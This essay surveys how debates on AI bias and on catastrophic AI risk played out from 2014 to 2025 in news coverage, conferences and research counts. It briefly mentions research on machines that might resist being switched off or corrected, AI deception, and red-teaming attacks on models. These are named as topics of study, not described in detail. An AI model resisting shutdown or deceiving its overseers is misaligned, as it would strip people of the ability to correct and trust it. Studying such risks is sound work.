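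Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and now helped lead Google's ethical AI team, answered that biased data alone did not explain the harms of machine learning. LeCun replied that he had never said data was the only cause.

He was probably right about PULSE, since a program that has seen mostly white faces will tend to draw white faces. But his remark is inadequate as a general account of biased software. The hospital program had accurate cost records, and the fault was its makers' decision to predict cost. Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about COMPAS even though they used the same data. Loukides thought the more important questions were why data is biased and how to build teams that notice.

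Pedro Domingos, who had dismissed Musk's fears in 2017, made the opposite objection to the word. *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020) quotes his opinion article from that December, in which he called algorithms "mathematically incapable of bias" and claimed that "debiasing" them meant adding bias. An adjustment can pull predictions away from the data, which adds bias in the statistical sense. But a program that learns from examples always has inductive bias, and Amazon's engineers had found their hiring program marking down graduates of women's colleges even though no one had adjusted it for political reasons.

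### Gebru leaves Google

Gebru's employment at Google ended that month. She had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. They warned that such models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from collections of text too large for anyone to check, and produce fluent writing that readers may mistake for understanding. Google had told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

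Jeff Dean, the head of AI research at Google, told staff that the paper had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline, although they normally needed two weeks. He said it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and on reducing their bias. According to Dean, Gebru wrote that she would leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her whom the managers had consulted, so Google accepted her resignation.

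Gebru said that Google had fired her and that she had not resigned. In her account, she had offered to agree on a leaving date after her holiday if the company could not meet her conditions. But it ended her employment at once, citing an email in which she had complained to colleagues about its treatment of women and minority staff. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company.

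In both accounts, she set conditions and Google acted before she had chosen a date. The accounts differ on whether she resigned and whether the review was normal. In his objection about bias, Dean treated it as a problem on which engineers were making progress, while the paper also raised the question of whether companies should keep building larger models. The case gives some support to the suspicion that a company would welcome repairs to its product more readily than doubts about it, but it is a single case and the parties dispute why it happened.

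### Attempts to join the two debates

Some researchers thought that people worried about present harms and people worried about future ones were wrong to quarrel. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". He proposed instead to distinguish people who develop AI out of intellectual interest from people who develop it for the benefit of society, which would make critics of biased software and people who fear superintelligence allies.

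Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, gave people working on present problems and people studying the far future practical reasons to heed each other. Policies and partnerships created now to deal with privacy or bias could strongly affect how people handle much more capable systems later. Those working on present problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those who study the far future.

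A year later Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mixed up four separate matters:

- *capabilities*: whether the AI in question exists now or would be much more advanced
- *impacts*: whether its effects come soon or far in the future
- *certainty*: how well people understand the problem
- *extremity*: how large the harm could be

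A biased hiring program is near-term in every respect, and a machine that escapes human control is long-term in every respect, but some problems combine features of both. For example, present software might deepen an inequality that lasts for generations. That problem involves existing technology, distant effects, much uncertainty and possibly enormous harm, so neither near-term nor long-term researchers would readily claim it. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected such problems, and focused most of their own work on them.

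They also used the scheme to explain why people in the two camps talked past each other, as in the dispute over Oren Etzioni's survey of AI researchers. They thought Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. They asked researchers to state such assumptions openly, and noted that some differences were moral. For example, someone who gives priority to the worst-off people alive may choose to work on social justice whatever the odds of a later catastrophe.

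Prunkl and Whittlestone raised the lasting effects of present injustice as a research question but did not answer it. They did not explain how software would make an inequality irreversible or say whether "very long-lasting" meant decades or centuries, which someone who compares every danger with extinction would want to know.

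## What newspapers printed, 2015 to 2020

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo wrote in 2016 that hypothetical dangers dominated public debate about AI, but they gave no count of articles. Several groups of researchers have since counted articles in archives of mostly American and British news. Much of the coverage they found warned of neither bias nor catastrophe.

### Mostly business news

Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), studied eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, from running shoes to sex robots, according to *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* from the Reuters Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the study. A third of the articles relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives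 and other senior managers, six times as many as relied on government.

About one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk, but this is weak evidence of interest in extinction, because Musk was also in the news for his cars. Left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy, while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and geopolitics. So conservative British papers that didn't cover bias were not, on the whole, writing about human extinction instead.

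Chuan and colleagues drew a random sample of 399 articles published in five American newspapers between January 2009 and September 2018. They sampled each paper in proportion to its output, so more than half of the articles came from the *New York Times*. The main topic was business and the economy in 143 articles, science and technology in 96, threats from AI in 34, and ethics in 25.

### A map of the critical articles

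In the largest study, the French *Robots vs algorithmes*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) searched 47 general news sources, 27 American and 20 British, for articles from 2015 to 2019 containing terms such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "machine learning". After excluding articles about Amnesty International, Air India and the artist Ai Weiwei, which a search for "AI" also finds, they had 29,342 articles. The yearly number rose by 163 per cent between 2015 and 2019, while the number of articles about art, culture, economics or technology in general stayed fairly level.

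To select only the critical articles, Crépel and Cardon labelled about 2,000 headlines by hand and trained a program to recognise headlines critical of an algorithm, an AI or a robot. They counted "Robots put jobs at risk" as critical, but not "AI to create more than 7m jobs". The program picked out 2,091 articles, about 7 per cent of the total. Because it classified articles by their headlines, it would have missed an article that discussed racism or extinction under a cheerful headline. Crépel and Cardon did not claim that their collection was representative.

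They then turned the full text of the critical articles into a map of terms. Software extracted 2,991 terms and linked any two that appeared in the same sentence. For example, a sentence about how an algorithm rated Black defendants would link "algorithm" to "black defendants". A second program placed strongly linked terms close together, and a third divided them into 23 clusters of terms that had more links with one another than with the rest. The researchers named the clusters and assigned each article to one. The table shows the five largest clusters and a small one that is relevant here.

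| Cluster | Share of critical articles | Typical subject | Trend, 2015 to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web algorithms | 22% | Facebook's news feed, YouTube recommendations, Google results | Fairly steady |
| Future of AI | 18% | Machines that surpass people or wipe them out | Fairly steady |
| Job automation | 14% | Robots that replace workers | High in 2017 and 2018, lower in 2019 |
| Killer robots | 11% | Autonomous weapons | High in 2017 and 2018, lower in 2019 |
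| Facial recognition | 10% | Surveillance in public places | Sharp rise in 2019 |
| Predictive algorithms | Between 1% and 4% | Software for police and courts | High in 2017 and 2018, lower in 2019 |

The "Future of AI" cluster comes closest to the catastrophic-risk framing. It contained about 376 articles, which is 1.3 per cent of everything Crépel and Cardon collected and fewer than two articles a year for each news source. Some were not about catastrophe, such as a *Guardian* article on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that AI would create a "useless class" of people. The catastrophic-risk framing also covers mass harm, so it could include articles about killer robots. Adding those would bring it to 29 per cent of the critical articles, but only about 2 per cent of AI coverage. These figures do not measure prominence, and a few front-page stories about Musk or Stephen Hawking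 may have shaped public debate more than hundreds of articles on inside pages.

Articles that use the bias framing are spread across the map's clusters on predictive algorithms, health, profiling and facial recognition, with no cluster of their own. The ProPublica investigation of COMPAS appears under predictive algorithms, and the study of the American hospital program under health. The largest cluster, on web algorithms, was mostly about other subjects, including an accusation that Facebook censored conservatives and a complaint that Google's results denied the Holocaust. One term in the same half of the map is "liberal bias", meaning a political slant. The map therefore doesn't show what share of articles were about unfair treatment of groups.

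### Robots and algorithms

Terms about machines that act on their own, such as weapons, cars and sex robots, fell on the left of the map. Terms about software inside phones, websites and government offices fell on the right, and chatbots and voice assistants fell in between. Crépel and Cardon drew a line down the middle and compared the vocabulary on each side. The "robots" half held 53 per cent of the critical articles and the "algorithms" half 47 per cent. They chose the line to make the halves similar in size, so the near-equal split does not show that editors gave the two subjects equal space.

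To find the verbs typical of each half, they calculated a score for each verb:

score = log (the verb's frequency in the algorithms half ÷ its frequency in the robots half)

Suppose "censor" made up 4 of every 1,000 verbs in the algorithms half and 1 of every 1,000 in the robots half. The ratio would be 4 and the score positive. A verb equally common in both halves would score 0, and one more common in the robots half would score below 0. The researchers scored expressions of time the same way. For victims, companies and people, they compared the most prominent terms in each half.

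| | Robots half | Algorithms half |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | "Humans", "humankind"; less often workers, drivers, soldiers | Users, children, women, Black people, gay and trans people |
| Verbs | Destroy, kill, enslave, surpass, replace | Censor, spy, track, discriminate, amplify |
| Time | "The next 50 years", "coming decades" | "This week", "recent months" |
| Companies | Tesla, Uber, IBM, Boston Dynamics, often just a "firm" | Facebook, Google, Amazon, YouTube, Twitter, Microsoft |
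| People | Musk, Bostrom, Isaac Asimov | Donald Trump, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai |
| Institutions | The Pentagon, Human Rights Watch | The US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission, the ACLU |

The scores measure contrast, not abundance. "Enslave" can be typical of the robots half and still be rare there.

Crépel and Cardon called the language of articles about robots prophecy and the language of articles about algorithms critique. In their view, the articles about robots predict a disaster for all of humanity at an uncertain date, which makes it hard to say who is responsible or what a government should do. The articles about algorithms usually involve a company, a victim and a law. Bias was easier to define and act on for the same reason, which helped it get into company principles and fairness toolkits. This difference was already present in the daily press.

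The contrast is overstated for part of the robots half. Its typical terms also include "ban", "petition" and "human oversight", and Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a treaty against autonomous weapons. A soldier or a truck driver is a more definite victim than "humankind". The vagueness is probably mainly in the articles about the future of AI, which share the half with two large clusters about weapons and jobs.

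Crépel and Cardon also thought that the press described recent AI with old science-fiction images that had little to do with it, because deep learning, the method behind it, did not descend from earlier attempts to build autonomous machines. That objection is weaker now that programs built with deep learning carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Articles about algorithms shared a theme with the other half of the map. They often described algorithms as "black boxes" that not even their makers could explain, which Crépel and Cardon took as a trace of the older story about a machine nobody can control. They suggested, without testing it, that this image made criticism of algorithms more dramatic and helped it to reach politicians and the public. If so, the fear of runaway machines gave warnings about bias some of their force. The *Telegraph*'s headline on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which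 called it a "Hitler-loving sex robot", is an example of a story about racist software that borrowed from the other half of the map.

### Loss of control without bias, and bias without loss of control

Two other archive studies each left out one of the dangers. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) covered the *New York Times* from 1986 to mid-2016. Its sample was over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", drawn from more than three million articles. Three paid online workers marked the hopes and worries in each paragraph.

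Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Still, the share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control of AI more than tripled from the 1980s, though there were only 231 mentions in 30 years. Fast and Horvitz also counted a worry even if only one of the three workers marked it. In a test on military uses of AI, this rule caught every known case, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it accepted did not belong. Requiring two votes removed all the mistakes but missed about 40 per cent of the real cases. Using a program trained on these labels, they found a similar rise in the fear of losing control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015.

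The study's list of worries included jobs, war, machines without ethics and slow progress in research, but not bias. The researchers knew about the issue, because their introduction mentions ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, but their data stop at about the time the investigation was published. The study therefore shows that fear of losing control was rising in one important newspaper before bias became a major story there, but it cannot show what happened to that fear afterwards.

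For *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) collected 3,098 articles published from January 2010 to May 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and two technology publications, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. A program grouped the articles by vocabulary into 14 frames, such as governance, healthcare and weapons. A second program searched each article for words that signalled any of four risks. One of the risks was "data bias", signalled by words such as "discrimination", "racism" and "sexism".

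| Risk | Articles that mention it | Share of all 3,098 |
|---|---|---|
| Data bias | 931 | 30% |
| Surveillance | 756 | 24% |
| Cyber-crime and cyber-war | 621 | 20% |
| Disinformation | 279 | 9% |

These shares come from the article counts. A chart in the paper gives 56 per cent for data bias, which doesn't match the counts. They put data bias in 53 per cent of the 1,761 articles that mention at least one of the four risks, and in a smaller share of all 3,098 articles.

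Bias was most common in articles about governance, where 204 of 294 (69 per cent) mentioned it. Governance was a new subject, with 2 articles in 2012 and 84 in 2019. So when these four publications began to write about regulating AI, most of their articles used the language of discrimination. Only 20 of their 179 articles on AI development (11 per cent) did.

A word search cannot separate the different senses of "discrimination". The program scored 61 of the 110 articles about AI weapons as mentioning data bias. Some may well have been about biased software. Many of the others were probably counted because critics of autonomous weapons doubt that a machine can discriminate between fighters and civilians, as the laws of war require soldiers to do. Two people checked a random sample of 210 articles and mostly agreed with the program, but a sample of that size would contain only about seven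 articles on weapons.

The study's four risks did not include loss of control or extinction. An article that warned of the end of humanity without using any of the listed words would have counted as mentioning no risk. Bias came first among the four, but the study cannot show that concern about bias grew at the expense of concern about catastrophe.

### Ethics, bias and threats

Among the archive studies, only the one by Chuan and colleagues followed ethics and threats from year to year in the same newspapers. Ethics was a topic in 8.1 per cent of the 2017 articles (about 10) and 26.8 per cent of the 2018 articles (38), although the collection for 2018 stopped in the middle of September. The share of articles about threats from AI also rose in 2018, to a record, so there was no sign that articles about ethics were replacing them in the year when this would have been easiest to see.

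"Ethics" was a broader category than bias. One of the articles was about using AI against the illegal wildlife trade, and most mentioned privacy or misuse in only a sentence or two. The coders also rated how specifically each article described a risk, on a three-point scale. They gave their highest ratings to misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs, privacy and the technology's shortcomings, and lower ones to threats to human existence, runaway machines and unforeseeable dangers. This agrees with Crépel and Cardon's map, where the dates and victims in the robots half are vague. Reporters can describe a privacy breach in detail because it has happened, so the ratings reflect the available evidence as well as the quality of the journalism.

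In *AI in the headlines* (2020), Ouchchy, Coin and Dubljević looked only at articles on the ethics of AI. They searched a news database for English-language articles, published from 2013 to October 2018, in which a term for AI appeared within two words of "ethics", "moral" or a similar word. After removing duplicates and irrelevant results, they had 254 articles, 129 of them from 2018. The most common ethical issue was prejudice, with 57 articles, followed by privacy with 55, transparency with 45 and the loss of jobs with 39. They also had a heading for "control of AI" but gave no total for it.

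The search favoured subjects that newspapers discussed using the word "ethics". The *Guardian*'s 2015 report on Google Photos called the app racist, and CNET's report on the open letter spoke of a sociopathic supercomputer, but both could make their point without that word. The ranking describes articles that mention ethics by name, and prejudice was already the leading example in those by 2018.

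These articles mentioned prejudice 57 times but made recommendations specifically about bias, such as building measures into a model to control it, only three times. Writers more often called for ethical guidelines or public debate. Researchers had by then published many fairness metrics, but the articles covered little of that work. Seven articles cited the Three Laws of Robotics from Asimov's science fiction, almost as many as cited utilitarianism. Coin pointed out in NC State's *Talking About How We Talk About the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the laws are not a formal ethical framework.

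*Algorithmic Bias through the Media Lens* (Oyarzun Peralta, 2019), a study at the London School of Economics, used Google to find articles on algorithmic bias published by seven mainstream British news outlets and six technology publications between 1 January and 1 June 2018. Bias was the main subject of 78 of the 187 articles found (41.7 per cent) and a side issue in the rest.

About 53 per cent of the 187 articles were critical of algorithms or the companies behind them, 31 per cent were favourable, and the rest were neutral. Favourable articles were more common in the technology publications (37 per cent) than in the mainstream ones (22 per cent). Tone was hard to classify, since a second reader who classified 19 of the articles agreed with the first on only 74 per cent of them.

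Only 16 of the articles (8.6 per cent) connected bias with company profits. The articles usually explained bias as prejudice that software had copied from society, and they usually suggested more transparency and a more diverse workforce. Critics such as Julia Powles, who wanted to discuss monopolies and whether anyone should build a system at all, would have found this discussion narrow. However, 59 of the 154 articles that acknowledged a problem mentioned regulation from outside the industry.

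Oyarzun Peralta compared coverage before and after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke on 17 March 2018, when newspapers reported that a political consultancy had misused data from Facebook. Mainstream outlets printed 26 articles mentioning algorithmic bias in the period before the scandal and 50 in an equal period afterwards, while technology publications went from 61 to 50. The study had no comparison group, so the scandal may not have caused the mainstream rise, and its definition of bias was wide enough to include search results and news feeds that skew what people read. Still, the figures suggest that coverage of one present harm, the misuse of private data, can lead newspapers to write more about another rather than crowd it out.

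### Whether one warning pushed out the other

The studies chose their categories for different purposes, and those choices limit what they can contribute to the question of crowding out.

| Study | Period | Bias | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and Horvitz | 1986 to 2016 | No category | One of seven worries |
| Chuan and colleagues | 2009 to 2018 | A type of risk, and part of "ethics" | Types of risk, and part of "threat" |
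| Ouchchy and colleagues | 2013 to 2018 | "Prejudice", 57 articles | A heading with no published total |
| Crépel and Cardon | 2015 to 2019 | Scattered over several clusters | Most of one cluster |
| Oyarzun Peralta | January to June 2018 | The subject of the search | Not part of the search |
| Nguyen and Hekman | 2010 to 2021 | One of four risks | No category |

None of the studies found that stories about catastrophe fell as stories about bias rose. In the five American newspapers, coverage of both ethics and threats grew in 2018. In Crépel and Cardon's collection, articles on the future of AI appeared at a fairly steady rate. Articles about killer robots declined in 2019, but so did those about predictive software in courts and policing, the category that included the COMPAS story. An earlier paper by Crépel, Cardon and three colleagues, *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods*,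 says the two kinds of criticism "coexist" in the media.

This counts against a large displacement in either direction but does not rule out a smaller one. Newspapers had room for both subjects, because the yearly number of articles about AI more than doubled in Crépel and Cardon's sources, and the average article in Nguyen and Hekman's grew from 1,003 words in 2010 to 1,394 in 2020. If the number of articles on the future of AI stayed level while the total rose by 163 per cent, their share of AI coverage fell by more than half. The share of articles on web algorithms, whose number also stayed level, would have fallen as much, so the fall is no sign that articles on bias replaced those on the future of AI. But the archives do not show whether articles about extinction would have increased with the rest if newspapers had not covered biased software.

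A better count would use the same articles and check the full text of each for both dangers. Oyarzun Peralta's sample includes the headline "Women must act now, or male-designed robots will take over our lives". Crépel and Cardon's method would have had to put that article in a single cluster. People would also have to read enough of the articles on each subject to separate unfair treatment from a political slant, a statistical error or a soldier's duty to tell fighters from civilians.

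The count would have to be monthly, because yearly totals are too coarse to establish which subject moved first. It would also need a comparison group, and Brennen and Nielsen's finding about politics suggests right-leaning newspapers, which seldom mention bias. For example, left-leaning newspapers might print 100 articles on catastrophe in the year before they take up bias and 90 in the year after, while right-leaning newspapers go from 100 to 130. If coverage in the left-leaning newspapers would otherwise have grown by the same amount, taking up bias reduced it by 40 articles. Such a result would only be suggestive, because the two kinds of newspaper differ in other ways.

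Individual reporters might provide the best evidence of crowding out, because each can write only so many articles a year. Nguyen and Hekman identified 1,098 writers, but a handful produced a large part of the coverage. One of them, Cade Metz, wrote nearly 200 articles for *Wired* and the *New York Times*. If reporters who took up bias wrote less about superintelligence afterwards, while their colleagues on the same papers did not, that would be a sign of crowding out, which could easily be missed in a whole newspaper's totals.

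## What the conferences record

Conference programmes change more slowly than newspapers, because a researcher may need years to take up a new subject while a reporter can do so within a week. The programmes are therefore better evidence of what people committed themselves to. Many also name the conference's sponsors.

### FAT/ML, FAT* and AIES

On 12 December 2014, Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at the NIPS conference in Montreal. Their summary on the workshop's NIPS page mentions "growing anxieties" about machine learning in employment, healthcare, education and policing. It also cites a White House review that had warned of harms beyond the loss of privacy. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who was on a panel, described the day in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*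 (2014), a post on her blog, mathbabe. She wrote that when she left her job in 2011 to study such questions, she knew of nobody else who was thinking about them.

Offshoots followed for language processing, recommendation software and the web. Organisers planned the *Workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency on the Web* for Perth in April 2017, citing reports of "subtle biases reflecting historic discrimination" in search advertising, image recognition and pricing.

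The first full conference, FAT*, took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. According to the FAT* (2018) press release, a committee of 46 researchers had chosen 17 papers, and the organisers expected more than 450 people. The papers included *Gender Shades*. One keynote speaker was Latanya Sweeney of Harvard, whose 2013 study of search advertisements Crawford had cited. Alexandra Chouldechova, who had worked out why COMPAS's error rates differed, shared a prize for a study of software that helped a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania decide which calls to follow up. When the organisers announced the conference, they listed "codifying and entrenching biases" first among the risks of automated systems, ahead of reduced accountability.

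The organisers still used the name FAT* in the conference's *Program Schedule* (2020) for the January 2020 meeting in Barcelona, but had renamed it FAccT by the next meeting, in March 2021. By 2020, companies were teaching at the conference as well as helping to fund it. The Partnership on AI listed 2020 tutorials by Google on its What-If Tool, by IBM on software that explains AI decisions, and by Microsoft on "The Meaning and Measurement of Bias".

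Three weeks before the first FAT*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opened the first Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. The topics in its call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, included both fairness and "Controlling AI". According to Springer Professional, the organisers accepted 61 of 162 submissions. Their retrospective, *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), reports that the event sold out.

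| | FAT*, February 2018 | AIES, February 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 17 | 61 |
| People | More than 450 expected | More than 300 registered |
| Funders | Google, Facebook Research, the MacArthur Foundation and others | The Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, DeepMind Ethics & Society, IBM, PricewaterhouseCoopers, Tulane University |
| Topics related to bias | Fairness, accountability and transparency are the whole subject | "Fairness and Transparency in AI systems" |
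| Topics related to loss of control | None in the name or announcement | "Value alignment", "Human-level AI", "Controlling AI" |

The two lists of funders have no name in common, and only the AIES list includes charities that worry about extinction. AIES opened with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists an invited talk the next morning, followed by an hour on value alignment, meaning how to give machines the goals people want them to have. One paper in that hour, by Ryan Carey, was about whether machines that learn their goals from people would still let people switch them off if their programmers had made mistakes. The next hour, in the same room, was on bias and fairness, and the economist Jason Furman chaired both.

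Each hour of talks ended with a discussion among that hour's speakers, so the timetable did not put Carey on a panel with the people who measured bias, though they shared a poster session that morning. Four of the 32 papers presented as talks were in the session on bias. Carey's was the only one of the 32 whose title clearly referred to machines that resist correction. By that measure, loss of control was a minor subject even at AIES.

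Researchers who worked on accidents and control had no annual conference comparable to FAT*. They met at workshops attached to larger events, such as "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", which ran at two machine-learning conferences in 2016, the year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. In March 2018 AAAI held seven small symposia at Stanford. One was on "Ethics, Safety and Trustworthiness in Intelligent Agents", and another had "Cognitive Bias" in its title, with "bias" in the psychologists' sense that Yudkowsky had used.

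### A search of 110,108 titles

Workshop papers often go unpublished, so a count of published papers mostly misses them. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from the main conferences and journals for 28 words or phrases, including "ethics", "privacy", "racist" and "unemployment". They found 16 matches in 6,509 titles at NIPS and 7 in 3,568 at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. Even in 2017, each conference had only three.

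The list of terms that Prates and colleagues used included "machine bias", the title of ProPublica's investigation. It had no term for loss of control, although they took some of their terms from the topics of AIES, which included "Controlling AI". They had tried "control" but dropped it because robotics papers use it for ordinary control systems. They did not replace it with "superintelligence", "alignment" or "safety", so their count cannot show how rare papers on loss of control were. They thought human-level AI was still far off, and wrote that calls to regulate AI often confused science with science fiction.

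The list was not much better at finding papers on bias. "Machine bias" was a journalist's headline, and researchers gave their papers other titles. Two of the best-known papers on the subject appeared at NIPS in 2016, and neither title contains any of the 28 terms. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", by Hardt, Price and Srebro, proposed equal error rates. The other paper, whose title contains "Debiasing", proposed removing gender from word vectors.

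Some of the words also matched unrelated titles. Prates and colleagues removed irrelevant papers by hand, but one group of engineering journals still had about one match for every three titles in 1992, long before AI ethics was fashionable. This is probably because "law" was on the list, and engineers call a rule that governs a machine's movements a "control law".

Prates and colleagues acknowledged that workshops on ethics existed, but they complained that the main tracks of the leading conferences had neglected the subject, and they suggested giving it its own tracks. The errors in the word list are too small to overturn their complaint. Ten missing papers at NIPS in 2017 would have made up less than 2 per cent of that year's programme.

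### The impact statements of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) required every paper to include a statement of its "broader impact", covering both good and bad consequences for society. The statement did not count towards the page limit. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, noted that the official guidance was short and somewhat contradictory. The organisers promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but warned that they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

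*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Their average length was 169 words, about one paragraph. About 10 per cent of papers in effect had no statement, only something like "Not applicable". This figure was 25 per cent for papers on theory and 1 per cent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which has several pages on bias.

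Ashurst and colleagues listed the 30 words related to effects on society that appeared most often in the 1,898 statements. "Privacy" appeared 403 times, "biases" 334, "bias" 307, "fairness" 243 and "safety" 202. No word for catastrophe or extinction was on the list, so none appeared more than about 200 times. Because these are counts of words rather than papers, a single long statement such as GPT-3's could add many.

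Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen statements and sorted the consequences described in them, developing the categories as they read. Efficiency was the most common of the 11 categories, appearing in 30 per cent of statements, followed by bias or fairness in 24 per cent, robustness and reliability in 21 per cent, and privacy in 19 per cent. The environment appeared in 10 per cent and jobs in 6 per cent. There was no category for catastrophic harm or loss of control.

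Most of the passages counted in the 24 per cent concerned discrimination, but some authors used "bias" in the statistical sense, to mean an error of measurement. One team wrote that finding clusters in a network helps in "reducing bias" when researchers measure the effect of an intervention. Another wrote that if its method for cleaning up images failed, it could lead to "biases or failures" in other systems. Nanayakkara and colleagues could not tell which kind of bias this team meant.

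The broader impact statements are weak evidence of what researchers feared. Authors had to discuss the effects of one paper, and someone who had proved a theorem about optimisation had little reason to mention extinction, however much it worried them. Bias was easier to discuss because many methods learn from data, and any data might be unrepresentative. Authors also spent little time on the statements. Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault surveyed 50 researchers for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), and most had spent less than two hours on theirs.

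People close to the catastrophic-risk debate had some influence on the compulsory statement. The NeurIPS website linked to an unofficial guide by Ashurst, Allan Dafoe and others, published by a research group that was then part of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In 2021 the organisers replaced the statement with a checklist on which authors indicated whether they had discussed any negative effects on society.

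### Safety papers since 2020

Two recent studies count both kinds of research at the same conferences, starting in 2020. For *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, to find out whether research on AI safety dealt with harm to Black people. The papers came from ten conferences, including NeurIPS, FAccT and AIES.

The model classified 34 papers from 2020 as safety research, 0.5 per cent of the total, and 318 as ethics research, most of them about fairness or privacy. Published research on ethics was thus about nine times as large as that on safety at the end of the period in which newspapers and companies had argued over the two concerns. By 2025 safety had overtaken ethics, with 1,282 papers (6.4 per cent) against 1,213 (6.0 per cent).

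The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled over those years, so it did not fall as safety research grew. Ethics papers also kept appearing at general conferences. The seven general conferences on machine learning and language accepted 836 of them in 2025, more than twice as many as all ten venues accepted in 2020. Ethics research might have grown faster without the interest in safety, but these counts cannot show whether it would have.

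The definition of safety explains much of the result. Silva and Oduro counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems to prevent harms such as misuse and loss of control. The model also classified as safety any study of how AI models work internally, even toy models, and these interpretability papers made up 35 per cent of the category. Another 38 per cent were about attacking models to find their weaknesses or training them to behave as people want. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, dealt with controlling AI systems that might resist, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities or biological weapons.

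Most of the rise in "safety" from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent came from work on making language models understandable and well behaved. That work may help to prevent a catastrophe, but most of it doesn't study one. Under a stricter definition that excludes the group of papers on understanding models, safety still grew from about 15 papers in 2020 to about 865 in 2025.

Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities, while about one in ten ethics papers mentioned race. Part of this gap arose because the model was instructed to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless they treated it mainly as a safety problem. Silva and Oduro acknowledged this and had the model separately record the vocabulary each abstract used for the harm. Of 254 papers that focused on race, 3 described the harm in safety terms, alone or alongside ethics terms.

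Some of those 254 papers studied safety measures. Several found that filters for abusive language or methods for making a model less toxic worked badly for people who write in African American English. These papers still described the fault as an ethical one. Silva and Oduro concluded that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on "whose harm is at stake" rather than how severe it is.

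The counts are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. Researchers usually take their vocabulary from the field they publish in, and 139 of the 254 papers appeared at FAccT, AIES and a smaller conference on equity. Researchers submitting there would probably call racial harm unfair whatever they thought of its severity. The model also processed only abstracts, so it missed any discussion of race in the body of a safety paper. The results do show that in 2025 AI researchers still usually described racial harm in terms of "bias" and "fairness" rather than "safety".

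Silva and Oduro used a language model instead of a keyword search partly because "bias" can have a social or a statistical meaning. But when one of them checked a sample of the disputed classifications by hand, the papers the model had wrongly kept included some that used "bias" only in the statistical sense.

AIES has largely lost its original mix of ethics and safety research. The three ethics conferences in the study published 1,708 papers in six years, 63 of them about safety. When Bo and colleagues surveyed people from both fields in 2026, they classed AIES with FAccT as a venue focused on ethics and recruited mainly through the newer conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

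### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied papers and the people who wrote them. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, kept those that contained at least one of 216 keywords, and used a language model to remove the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They scored each paper by the share of its keywords that were about safety rather than ethics, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. They classed papers that scored 1 as safety, those that scored 0 as ethics, and the rest as mixed.

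They scored authors in the same way and drew a network of the 4,564 who had written at least two of the papers. Both authors belonged to the same community in 83.1 per cent of collaborations. The figure was 73.5 per cent for collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2 per cent for those that involved an ethics researcher. These two figures are lower because each includes all the collaborations between the communities, which the overall figure counts only once. Of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each.

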